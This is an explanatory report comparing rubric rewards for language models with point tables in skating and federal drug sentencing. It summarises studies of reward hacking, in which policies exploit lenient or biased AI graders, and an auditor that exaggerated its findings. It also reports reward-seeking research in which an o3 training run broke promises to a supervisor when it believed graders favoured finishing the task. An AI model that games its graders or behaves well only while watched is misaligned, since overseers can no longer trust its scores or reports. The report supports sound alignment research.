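Compensation makes sense when one achievement can substitute for another, or when the designer wants people to take risks. Suppose a skater who can always land a triple Lutz with a neutral grade is deciding whether to try a quadruple. Under the 2017/18 values, the quadruple earned more points than the triple even if she fell every time, provided she completed the rotation. Under the current values, she needs to land it about 17% of the time to break even. If a fall reduced the jump's value to zero, she would need to land it 51% of the time, even with no further deduction. Rule-makers who want skaters to attempt harder jumps therefore have a reason to award some points for failed ones.

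The weighted sum also suits tasks that call for breadth. On a test that rewards thorough surveys of research, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that ProRubric scored slightly below the weighted sum at both model sizes, because it sometimes left out niche methods that the weighted-sum model listed.

A veto is easier to justify when nothing else in the answer can make up for the omission. Advice about rest and fluids, for example, doesn't help someone who should have called an ambulance. But the grader has to recognise the essential item reliably. If it wrongly rejects 5% of the items an answer has met, and its errors are independent, a weighted sum loses 5% of its points on average, while a group of five items that must all pass fails 23% of the time.

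Strict rules can also leave a policy with little to learn from. If a policy meets each of 30 items 90% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all 30 in 4% of its answers. All eight answers to a prompt would then fail about 71% of the time, and the policy would learn nothing from them. When the researchers merged each rubric into a single all-or-nothing group, about two thirds of the sets of eight received identical rewards. Appropriateness was as high as with ProRubric, but coverage was 1.5 points lower.

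One possible compromise is a cap, like the limit on a judge's starting grade after a fall. In the triage example, the designer could keep the weighted sum but cap any answer without triage at 0.2. Triage alone earns 0.3, so any answer that includes it would beat every answer that doesn't. A weak policy could still earn something for its first two pieces of advice, but after that only triage would raise its score. The study didn't test such a cap, and the cap would still fail if all eight answers reached 0.2 without including triage, because their scores would be equal.

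## Who decides whether an item is met

A point table sets how many points a fact is worth, but someone still has to decide whether the fact has been established. Lawyers who want a different result therefore try to influence that decision. An AI grader faces a similar problem, because a policy can raise its score either by meeting an item or by writing something that the grader mistakes for meeting it.

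### Crack cocaine at 280 grams

Federal drug law sets a ten-year minimum sentence for trafficking more than a certain weight of a drug. For crack cocaine the threshold was 50 grams until August 2010, when the Fair Sentencing Act raised it to 280 grams. These minimums come from statutes, not the sentencing grid, so they continued to bind judges after the grid became advisory in 2005.

The drug weight in a case can differ from what the police found. Prosecutors can add amounts that informants describe, and each member of a conspiracy can be held responsible for everything the group sold. If the amount seized understates the offence, the guidelines require the court to estimate the weight.

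Tuttle (2025), in *Racial Disparities in Federal Sentencing*, compared the recorded weights in 41,253 crack cases from before the change with those in 9,020 cases from after it. The share between 280 and 290 grams rose from 0.5% to 3.8%. It rose by 3.4 percentage points for black and Hispanic defendants and by 1.4 points for white defendants. The later period includes only 544 white defendants, about nine of them in that range, so the gap could have been due to chance. Tuttle ran 500 simulations in which white defendants fell in the range at the same rates as the others, and only six produced a gap as large as the real one.

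Tuttle then tested several explanations:

| Possible explanation | What the records show |
|---|---|
| Lawyers bargained larger weights down to 280 grams | The share above 290 grams didn't fall, but the share between 50 and 280 grams did |
| Offenders dealt in larger amounts | Seizures and surveys show no such increase among black and Hispanic people |
| Police aimed for 280 grams | Seized amounts don't cluster there |
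| States sent their larger cases to federal court | Florida's own share of large cases stayed the same while clustering grew in its federal courts |
| Black and Hispanic defendants had been dealing in larger amounts all along | Before 2010, weights between 60 and 280 grams had nearly the same distribution in both groups |

The fall between 50 and 280 grams was large enough to account for about 80% of the new cluster, with a margin of error from 48% to 114%.

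The cluster appears in prosecutors' own case files. Among prosecutors with at least ten drug cases after 2010, about 30% had an unusually high share at 280 to 290 grams. A single case was usually enough to put someone in this group, but two methods that allow for chance gave similar figures, between 22% and 30%. Prosecutors whose cases had clustered at the old 50-gram threshold were more likely to have cases at the new one, and those who moved to another district tended to continue the practice there. Judges with many 280-gram cases showed no such pattern at other thresholds.

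The racial gap remained among defendants with similar education or criminal records. It was largest in states where people searched Google more often for a racial slur. Tuttle treats this as suggestive evidence of prejudice because the search data cover states, not individual prosecutors.

After 2010, defendants recorded with 280 to 290 grams were sentenced to 11.4 years on average, compared with 9.6 years for those recorded with 270 to 280 grams. The Fair Sentencing Act still shortened crack sentences by about 1.3 years overall, so prosecutors offset only part of the reform.

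Tuttle found no clustering at the sentencing grid's own weight thresholds. Prosecutors have less reason to push a weight above a threshold that the judge can ignore.

Until June 2013, a judge could decide the drug weight at sentencing if the evidence made it more likely than not. That month, the Supreme Court ruled in *Alleyne v. United States* that a jury must find, beyond reasonable doubt, any fact that raises a minimum sentence. In prosecutors' files, the share of cases at 280 to 290 grams fell from 9.1% in 2011–2013 to 6.8% in 2014–2016.

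A comparison of cases received shortly before and after the ruling suggests a sudden drop of about 15 percentage points, but that estimate is very uncertain, and with a window of only 60 days on each side it can't be distinguished from zero. The Attorney General complicated matters in August 2013 by telling prosecutors not to charge these weights against some non-violent defendants. But that instruction covered only defendants with short criminal records, and two thirds of those in the cluster had longer ones. The ruling probably reduced the practice, even though the threshold and the penalty stayed the same.

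### Bargains over charges, facts and dates

Prosecutors can also use their control of the facts to lower a sentence. Schulhofer and Nagel (1989), in *Negotiated Pleas Under the Federal Sentencing Guidelines*, studied four federal jurisdictions during the first fifteen months of the guidelines, mainly through interviews. They found that lawyers mostly followed the guidelines but got around them in "an identifiable minority of cases". The four jurisdictions were not a random sample, so the findings don't give a national percentage.

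The lawyers bargained in several ways. In charge bargaining, the prosecutor drops a charge in return for a guilty plea. In fact bargaining, the two sides agree on a version of events that leaves out something the table would count, such as part of a fraud loss. Date bargaining was possible only in the early years. The guidelines applied to crimes committed after they took effect on November 1, 1987, so the lawyers could avoid the table by agreeing on an earlier date.

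Such bargains are hard to police because both sides benefit. Schulhofer and Nagel point out that prosecutors often care more about winning a conviction than about the length of the sentence, and that a plea saves both sides a trial. About 85% of federal convictions came from guilty pleas, so in most cases nobody in the courtroom had much reason to raise a fact the lawyers had agreed to omit.

In Minnesota, bargaining had already shifted from sentences to charges after the state adopted sentencing guidelines. Between 1978 and 1982, bargains over the sentence fell from 60% to 26% of cases, while bargains over charges rose from 21% to 31%. In the state's second-largest county, charge bargaining tripled. The US Justice Department cited Minnesota in its handbook for the federal guidelines as a reason to consider charge bargains more often. It told prosecutors not to bargain away serious charges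 that were "readily provable", but let them decide which charges those were.

The guidelines still constrained judges. Congress had seen evidence that sentences for similar crimes varied between judges in the same district, and sometimes between cases before the same judge. It therefore required in the 1984 law that the top of each prison range exceed the bottom by no more than 25% or six months, whichever was greater. Two judges who accepted the same facts then had to give similar sentences unless they could justify a departure.

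Schulhofer and Nagel concluded that the guidelines had also brought considerable order and consistency to prosecutors' charging and bargaining. Their judgement is not fully independent, because Nagel was a member of the Sentencing Commission. It is also an early judgement of guidelines that more than 200 federal judges had ruled unconstitutional before the Supreme Court upheld them in 1989.

A table can make judges more consistent while leaving unequal treatment in the facts they receive. Tuttle describes a 2014 study by Rehavi and Starr that followed federal cases from arrest to sentence. Black defendants received harsher sentences than white defendants arrested for the same crime, mainly because of prosecutors' decisions to bring charges with a mandatory minimum. Comparing only people convicted of the same charge would have missed this, because it takes the charge as given. Rehavi and Starr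 acknowledged that people arrested for the same offence may still have behaved differently. The change at 280 grams is less open to this objection, because the two groups' recorded weights had looked very similar before it.

Giving judges more freedom doesn't remove this influence. Tuttle also cites studies by Fischman and Schanzenbach and by Yang, which found that after federal judges gained discretion, sentences became longer unequally by race. The increase was concentrated at mandatory minimums, where judges still had little choice.

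### A lenient grader and a strict one

In rubric training, an AI grader decides whether an answer meets each item, and it may have to check dozens of items per answer. Developers often use a cheap model for this. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the drawbacks of that choice. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on about 12,500 medical prompts, once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with the stronger and more expensive GPT-OSS-120B. They did the same with about 19,800 science prompts. Only the grader differed within each pair of runs.

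To check the graders, they had a panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) mark the same answers against the same rubrics. The panel played no part in training. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the items for which the policy had just started to earn credit, and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject / weight of all new credits

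If the policy newly earns credit for items worth 10 points, and the whole panel rejects items worth 4 of them, the rate is 40%. These were the results:

| Training grader | Subject | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
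| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

In medicine, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of items in the untrained model's answers, but by the end of training most of the new credit was undeserved. During training, a phrase that is wrongly credited raises the reward as much as a real improvement does. As the easy improvements run out, grading mistakes probably account for more of the reward still available. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters started with about the same rate of wrong credit, and it rose by about as much.

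The panel can make mistakes, but its members agreed with medical and scientific experts about as well as human graders agree with each other. Scores on HealthBench, which another model graded, followed the same pattern. Under GPT-4o-mini, the medical policy rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. Under GPT-OSS-120B, it scored 31.6% at step 450.

Mahmoud and colleagues used AI models to sort 53,447 undeserved credits by the kind of mistake. The examples here are invented, using items from the ear-pain table:

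| Grader's mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement as the whole | 36.0% | The reply names a painkiller but gives no dose for age or weight |
| Treats something implied as if the reply stated it | 34.6% | The reply says that most earaches clear up in a few days, and the grader counts this as saying when to go back |
| Accepts something related but different | 29.4% | The reply says that ear infections can be serious, and the grader counts this as naming warning signs |

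GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same. Rubric writers can therefore prepare for the same kinds of mistakes whichever grader they use.

One way to prepare is to test each item before training. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) describes a procedure in which the item's writer grades an answer by hand and checks that the AI grader agrees. The writer then edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the grader's verdict changes too. One item required a poem to "avoid alliteration", and the grader failed a poem for the words "his heart". The writer fixed this by defining alliteration as repeated consonant sounds at the start of stressed syllables. The procedure also breaks broad items into smaller parts, which should help with partly met requirements. However, it can only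 test answers that the writer thinks of, and a policy in training will produce many others.

Newer graders still wrongly pass some answers and wrongly fail others. In an example from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro passed an answer in English although the item required Chinese, because the user's prompt was in English. Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer for leaving out a statement that the item hadn't asked for.

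*PROBE* (2026), a study of whether AI agents obey written rules, includes a much harsher grader. The grader found violations in 77% of 207 cases, while the two human annotators, who also wrote the paper, found them in 20%. For one rule that the researchers classed as critical, every violation the grader reported was false. Overly strict grading gives a policy fewer undeserved points, but it penalises good conduct and can teach the policy to avoid such conduct.

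### A strong grader and an incomplete rubric

Better grading also did less for overall quality than one would expect from the exploitation rates. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong grader with those of the untrained model. The three panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

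They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained with the strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Items that rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, held 90.2% of the rubrics' weight. Only 8.6% went to items that checked whether the content was correct or required something to be left out. During training, the share of inclusion items that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and omission items it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more false claims.

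The researchers argue that this imbalance is hard to avoid when writing a rubric. An expert can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not all the ways an answer could mislead or ramble. A grader that applies such a list perfectly will still reward a long answer that contains several errors. ProRubric's failure clauses are one attempt to add the missing penalties.

In a separate comparison, overall quality fell less with the strong grader than with the weak one, by 0.95 points rather than 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 rather than 1.65 in science. The link between the kinds of item and the lower quality is a correlation, because Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a policy on rubrics with more penalties. They also ran each version only once. The judges of overall quality were AI models, although all three agreed on the direction.

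### Detecting and slowing the exploitation

A panel of leading models is too expensive to grade every training answer, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper method, with no second grader, for telling when to stop training. The policy writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The smaller the difference, the more the policy has absorbed the rubric's requirements. In all four runs this measure closely tracked the panel's score, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak grader, the training score kept rising to the end, so it gave no reason to stop.

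In the same test, the untrained medical model scored 0.75 with the panel when it could read the rubric. After training with the weak grader, but without seeing the rubric, it never scored above 0.38. The model could already do most of what the items required, and showing it the rubric conveyed those items much better than hundreds of steps of reward did. However, a user who asks a new question doesn't supply a rubric.

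In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a grader, because it is hard to study how a policy finds weaknesses that nobody has identified. Their system, CHERRL, adds 0.5 to an ordinary rubric score whenever a second grader detects a chosen feature: particular words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself, or a fixed format. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on two tasks, following instructions and giving medical advice, with one planted bias per run. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478.

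The researchers could partly explain the timing with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps:

odds ratio = odds that a successful answer has the feature / odds that an unsuccessful answer has it

A ratio of 1 means that the feature is equally common in both. In the instruction-following runs, exploitation began at step 116 for the planted words (ratio 1.09), step 301 for the format (0.86) and step 478 for self-praise (0.53). The three exploited biases in the medical runs followed the same order. A feature that often accompanies good answers earns reward along with them, so the policy produces it more often and finds the bonus sooner. The evidence comes from only six runs, but it tentatively suggests that policies first exploit the biases that are hardest to tell apart from quality.

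Exploitation also lowered performance. The medical policy scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that reads the prompts, answers and scores in the training log and looks for the point where exploitation begins. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), the agent flagged all six exploited runs without access to the grader. Real cases should be harder to detect, because an ordinary grader has several overlapping biases, while each of these runs had a single, clearly defined one.

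*Rubric Dropout* tries to slow exploitation by making the reward less predictable. At each step, the method removes a random share of the rubric's items and grades all answers to the same prompt on the same shortened list. A trick that satisfies one item then increases the reward only some of the time. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini as the training grader and checked the results with a stronger model that cost about 20 times as much.

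Without dropout, the weaker grader's errors almost all favoured the policy. Both graders marked the medical policy's answers at step 600. On 41.5% of items, the weaker grader gave credit and the stronger one refused it. The reverse happened on only 2.5%. Dropping about half the items raised the average score the stronger grader gave late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout.

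Dropping 60% of the items made the medical result slightly worse than dropping none, probably because the remaining items no longer covered everything that mattered.

Repeated items weaken the method. One rubric in the study, about an elbow injury common in toddlers, had three items on the age after which the injury becomes rare. If the method independently drops each item half the time, at least one of the three remains in seven out of eight steps. The researchers therefore also tried dropping similar items together and reported further gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points.

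Those gains are uncertain. The largest, 2.8 points, comes from the medical runs with a 4-billion-parameter model, the only setting with two runs of each method. Dropping items separately scored 26.2% and then 23.1%, while dropping them in groups scored 25.1% and then 25.9%. The 2.8-point gain compares only the later runs. In the earlier runs, dropping items in groups scored 1.1 points lower. Dropout also doesn't correct the grader's errors or add missing items.

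### How far the parallel goes

Stricter fact-finding helped in both settings but did not solve the problem. After *Alleyne*, the share of cases just above 280 grams fell by about a quarter. In medicine, the exploitation rate stayed at around 20% with the strong AI grader but reached 65% with the weak one.

The two kinds of manipulation harm different people, though. A prosecutor who records 280 grams instead of 200 can add years to a defendant's sentence, but doesn't change what the defendant sold. A policy writes the answer that the grader reads, so learning to satisfy a careless grader changes its conduct, and the parent of the child with earache gets the name of a painkiller but no dose.

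A dealer who adjusts the amount he sells to suit the table would be a closer human counterpart to a policy. Tuttle looked for signs that offenders responded to the new threshold and found none. The crack cases are therefore good evidence of how officials find facts under pressure, but poor evidence of how people change their behaviour to suit a table.

A prosecutor who claims a weight and can't prove it also loses time and perhaps some reputation, so a higher standard of proof discourages weak claims from the start. But under most rubrics, a failed bluff loses no points. Suppose a strict grader accepts a vague remark about serious infections as "warning signs" only one time in five. On the ear-pain table, that remark still earns 0.8 points on average, while saying nothing earns 0. Unless another item penalises vague or misleading statements, training will continue to favour the bluff over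 silence.

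## Tables and learned models under the same training

A fair comparison would train two copies of one policy on the same prompts, one against a point table and one against a learned reward model, and then have independent judges rate the results. Few studies come close. Many compare a rubric only with an AI grader that has no rubric, and studies that include a learned reward model tend to pair the rubric with a more capable model.

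### Why errors among the best answers matter most

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) first works out which errors in a proxy score do the most damage. It uses an idealised form of training in which the policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(s·r), where r is the proxy score and s is the strength of the optimisation. Suppose r is the answer's rank according to the proxy, from 0 for the worst answer the untrained policy gives to 1 for the best. At s = 10, the top-ranked tenth of answers then makes up 63% of what the trained policy writes, and the bottom tenth makes up less than 0.01%. A proxy that puts the worst answers in completely the wrong order therefore does almost no harm.

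They measured quality by the win rate, the chance that an answer from the trained policy beats a random one from the untrained policy:

win rate = ∫₀¹ q(u) · s · e^(su) du / (e^s − 1)

Here u is the rank the proxy gives an answer and q(u) is its true rank. These are the results for a proxy that ranks everything correctly, one that reverses the order of the worse half, and one that reverses the order of the better half:

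| Strength s | Correct | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 66% | 63% | 60% |
| 5 | 81% | 79% | 63% |
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| 20 | 95% | 95% | 55% |

In each row, all three policies have moved the same distance from their starting point. When the proxy ranks the better half of the answers in reverse order, quality rises and then falls, much as it does in the curves Gao and colleagues measured, because the policy ends up writing the middling answers that the proxy ranks first.

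Rubrics are particularly weak at telling strong answers apart. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a girl has symptoms of a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro named the condition and called it an emergency, and each scored 18 out of 20. The researchers showed both answers to GPT-4.1, which had written the rubric, and asked it to improve the rubric to distinguish between them. The new version included an item for saying that the girl urgently needs a scan to confirm the diagnosis. Only one answer met it, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

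### Refined rubrics against a Bradley-Terry model

Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B-Base, on 5,000 medical prompts, with GPT-4.1-mini checking the items. In an appendix they trained the same policy against learned reward models. For each prompt they took a pair of answers, had GPT-4.1 choose the better one, and fitted the Bradley-Terry formula using another 8-billion-parameter model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Some pairs came from the policy itself and others from Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4.1 then compared each trained policy's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, the finished version of the same model:

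| Training reward | Win rate against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 30.0 |
| Rubric refined with one pair of Gemini answers | 26.5% | 31.6 |
| Rubric refined with four pairs of Gemini answers | 31.4% | 33.5 |
| Rubric refined with four pairs from a pool of 16 models | 34.4% | 35.1 |
| Learned from the policy's own answers | 26.8% | 30.4 |
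| Learned from Gemini answers | 22.4% | 28.0 |
| Learned from both | 30.7% | 30.3 |

The learned model beat the unrefined rubrics by 5 points on win rate and scored about the same on HealthBench. The rubrics did better only after GPT-4.1 refined them using several strong answers to each prompt.

Strong answers helped the rubrics much more than they helped the learned model. When the reward model was trained only on Gemini's answers, it produced a worse policy, presumably because it had been trained on little of the kind of text it then had to score. Adding Gemini's answers to the policy's own raised the win rate by 4 points but left the HealthBench score unchanged. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the extra pairs taught the reward model superficial features that GPT-4.1 favors. A rubric is less prone to this, since a difference between two answers affects the score only if someone writes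 it down as an item.

The rubrics and the reward model were not built from the same material, though. The best rubrics drew on answers from 16 leading models, while the reward model was trained on at most two pairs per prompt, and its training set was small. Zhang and colleagues note that other teams have successfully trained reward models on stronger models' answers by using up to 20 million examples. Few specialised fields have that many, which is a practical argument for rubrics in medicine but doesn't show that they would outperform reward models if data were plentiful.

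The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers from Qwen3-8B, the stronger model, to see whether refinement had improved them on strong answers, where the theory says it matters. The original rubrics matched GPT-4.1's choice on 40.3% of 1,000 prompts, and the rubrics refined with four Gemini pairs matched it on 49.2%. On weaker answers, from the untrained policy, the match rate rose only from 66.2% to 68.9%.

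Random guessing would be right half the time, but the researchers counted every tie as an error. If 30% of the pairs had tied, a rubric that was right on 40.3% of all pairs would have been right on 58% of those it separated. Ties also do less harm in training than reversals, because equal scores don't push the model towards either answer. So 49.2% is less alarming than it looks, but the best of these rubrics still failed to identify the better of two strong answers about half the time.

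Rubrics refined with answers from many models scored slightly lower on this test, at 47.9%, yet training with them produced the better policy. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. Still, accuracy on strong pairs can't fully explain the training results.

In longer runs, policies trained on the original rubrics, or on rubrics refined with a single pair, peaked early and then declined quickly. When the rubrics were refined over several rounds using diverse answers, the gains lasted much longer, but performance still declined near the end. These runs used only rubrics as rewards, so they don't show whether a policy trained on a learned reward model would have declined sooner.

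### Checklists against two leading reward models

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They took 130,000 instructions that people had given to chatbots and had a 72-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, write a checklist for each, with an importance weight from 0 to 100 for every item. The same model scored answers on each item from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 scores to reduce noise. Where a program could check an item, such as whether a text contains a certain word, they averaged the program's result with the model's score.

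The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller model from the same family. It wrote two answers to each instruction, and the score decided which was better. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs with the clearest differences and trained the policy to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. They repeated this with two learned reward models choosing the better answers, and again with the 72-billion-parameter model giving one overall mark without a checklist. These are the results on five tests:

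| Test | Untrained | Checklists | Skywork (learned, 27B) | ArmoRM (learned, 8B) | Overall mark, no checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, share of instructions followed | 79.9 | 80.3 | 78.5 | 78.3 | 77.8 |
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 71.4 | 75.3 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 84.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 54.6 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 51.0 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 36.2 | 37.1 | 41.5 | 38.1 | 33.4 |

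Checklists were the only reward that improved every result, but each kind of reward did best on the tests that resemble it. The first three tests check whether an answer meets a list of stated requirements, which is what the checklists reward. The last two compare whole answers with another model's, which is closer to what Skywork learned to predict, and Skywork beat the checklists by more than 4 points on AlpacaEval. The paper's title is therefore fair for instructions with many explicit requirements but doubtful for ordinary conversation.

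The last column shows that the 72-billion-parameter grader used with the checklists did worse on all five tests when it gave only an overall mark. Its size alone therefore can't explain why the checklists did better than the much smaller learned models. One example suggests how the checklists helped. When a user asked for a Spanish translation of a greeting, the grader without a checklist gave 100 both to a perfect translation and to a string of garbled text in several languages. With the checklist, it gave them 95 and 0.

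Skywork's scores also distinguished those two. On another prompt, which asked for a sentence containing "dense", Skywork scored two correct sentences about forests at 33 and 8, while the checklist grader gave both about 97. Viswanathan and colleagues attribute this gap to oversensitivity to wording. It could equally reflect a preference for the livelier sentence, which the checklist had no item for. Such a preference may be what helps Skywork on AlpacaEval.

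How the checklists were made also mattered. In the main method, the large model looked at answers of varying quality and then listed the ways an answer could fail. When it wrote them from the instruction alone, training lowered the IFEval result from 79.9 to 77.9, and the gain on FollowBench shrank from 3.9 points to 1.4. Zhang and colleagues' rubrics written from the prompt alone were also their weakest. A model that writes items without seeing any answers probably tends to restate the request, which gives the policy little new information.

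Training on the checklists also led to an early form of reward hacking, in which some policies wrote an overview of what an answer would contain instead of answering. The researchers fixed this by adding an item to every checklist, with the maximum weight, that required an answer to address the request directly and suit its context.

The learned models were much better at predicting which answer people prefer. On RewardBench's safety questions, checklist scores picked the right answer 71.4% of the time, against 93.0% for Skywork and 90.5% for ArmoRM. The researchers say their checklist method can't replace safety training. ArmoRM also did far better on reasoning questions, 97.3% against 88.5%, but the policy trained with it followed instructions less well, so accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons is a poor guide to how well a score works in training.

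The policy wrote its answers once, before training, so it had no new answers scored during training and little chance to exploit either score. The comparison's results are therefore better evidence of which score labels ordinary answers well than of which would remain reliable over hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning. Grading with checklists took 92 hours on eight high-end graphics processors, compared with about 3 hours for the training itself.

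### How much comes from the rubric

*Rubrics as Rewards* is often cited in favour of rubrics, but its main experiments compare them with an AI grader's overall mark from 1 to 10, not with a trained reward model. A rubric can help such a grader in two ways. It breaks the judgement into parts, and it passes on knowledge from whoever wrote it. One experiment by Gunjal and colleagues goes some way towards separating the two. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on another 1,000:

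| How the grader reached its mark | Without a reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| With an AI-written rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

In the top row, the grader could read the reference answer, and in the bottom row, the model that wrote the rubric had read it. A reference answer alone added 7.8 points, a rubric alone added 8.1, and the two together added 12.0. The two benefits overlap, so some of what the rubric adds is probably information that a good reference answer would also supply. The 4.2 points that the rubric adds beyond the reference answer are better evidence for the list format, but a stronger model wrote the rubrics and could have added medical knowledge that the reference answer left out.

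Gunjal and colleagues also tested whether graders of different sizes could tell answers that practitioners had approved from versions that the researchers had deliberately made worse. Rubrics improved accuracy at every size, and most for the smallest graders. A developer who can afford only a small grader therefore has more reason to write a good rubric, although a small grader is also easier to exploit once training starts.

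The choice of test probably exaggerates the benefit of rubrics. In the paper's main experiments, training with rubrics beat training on scores the grader gave without them by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, which uses physicians' rubrics, but by only 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The first result came from medical training and the second from science training, so the subject may account for part of the gap. GPT-4o-mini graded answers in both training and testing. Mahmoud and colleagues later found that much of the new credit given to a policy trained with that grader came from grading mistakes, which a test using the same grader would count as progress.

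Zhang and colleagues' results have a similar problem, by design. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, labelled the comparisons for the learned models and judged the final answers. Using one model for all three tasks treats both kinds of reward alike and removes disagreements between labeller and judge. But the win rates then measure how well the answers satisfy GPT-4.1, and people might prefer different answers. The HealthBench scores provide a partial check, but a policy can raise its score on detailed medical items while giving less appropriate advice.

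### Rules for reasoning, comparisons for judgement

DeepSeek used fixed rules instead of learned rewards for most of the reinforcement learning of its reasoning model R1. The rules checked final answers, ran code and verified the format. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company explains that a reward assigned by a model becomes easier to exploit as training progresses, because the policy can find shortcuts. This is the developer's stated reason, not the result of a published comparison. It supports having programs rather than models assign rewards, but it doesn't show that tables are better than learned scores. By the same reasoning, a rubric with an AI grader is also at risk, since a model still assigns the reward.

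DeepSeek still used some learned rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports that the last stage of training added preference models for helpfulness and safety alongside the rules for reasoning. According to the survey, this became feasible only once the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid. Rules worked where a program could recognise a right answer, and for other tasks DeepSeek used learned models and accepted the risk it had described.

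Comparing answers can also help without a learned reward model. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to question other AI models and uncover hidden behaviours. They first scored each investigation separately, either by how concerning its findings were or by a yes-or-no verdict. The auditor exploited both rewards, by provoking alarming behaviour or by stating conclusions it hadn't established. Having an AI judge compare two investigations of the same target proved more robust. The researchers also had to include targets without hidden behaviours to keep the auditor from raising too many false alarms. The best version scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6.

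This suggests that learned reward models may work well partly because they are trained on comparisons. A judge who sees two investigations side by side can notice that one is exaggerated, while a judge who scores each separately has to catch the exaggeration without a comparison. A rubric could have the same advantage if its grader compared two answers item by item.

### A policy that learns to please its grader

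The policies described so far exploited particular flaws, such as a generous grader or a missing item. A capable policy may also learn a more general strategy, called reward-seeking, of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, uses examples to distinguish it from reward hacking. The boat that circled in the lagoon was hacking its reward without a concept of reward. A coding model that considers faking its test results, and refrains only because a grader might notice, is seeking reward without hacking it. Its reason for behaving well disappears when nobody is checking.

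When a grader rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeking policy and a well-meaning one give the same answers, so a high score can't tell them apart. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. Telling the model in a prompt works badly, because capable models suspect a test. Instead, the researchers trained two copies of a model on invented news articles, papers and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward a certain feature, such as a particular way of writing a loop in code, while some other authority prefers the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, defines the measure as

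grader gap = rate of the feature if the grader favours it − rate if the grader favours the opposite

A model that ignores both parties has a gap near 0, and one that sides with the other authority has a negative gap.

The researchers applied this to several stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3, without the safety training that the company would normally add. In one test, a model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. These are the shares of runs in which it broke its promise:

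| Stage of training | Believes graders reward finishing the task | Believes graders reward honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both cases the model believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The gap also grew on average across 14 coding tests, though more on some than on others. The gap changed much less when the documents set users against the company's leadership, with no grader involved, so more training had not simply made the model more obedient to everyone.

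To check the method, the researchers used it on models that others had deliberately trained to cheat on tests. The gap rose from 33 points to 86 for a model based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. It changed far less for one based on Kimi K2.5, which matched the developers' impression that this model had absorbed the cheating less deeply.

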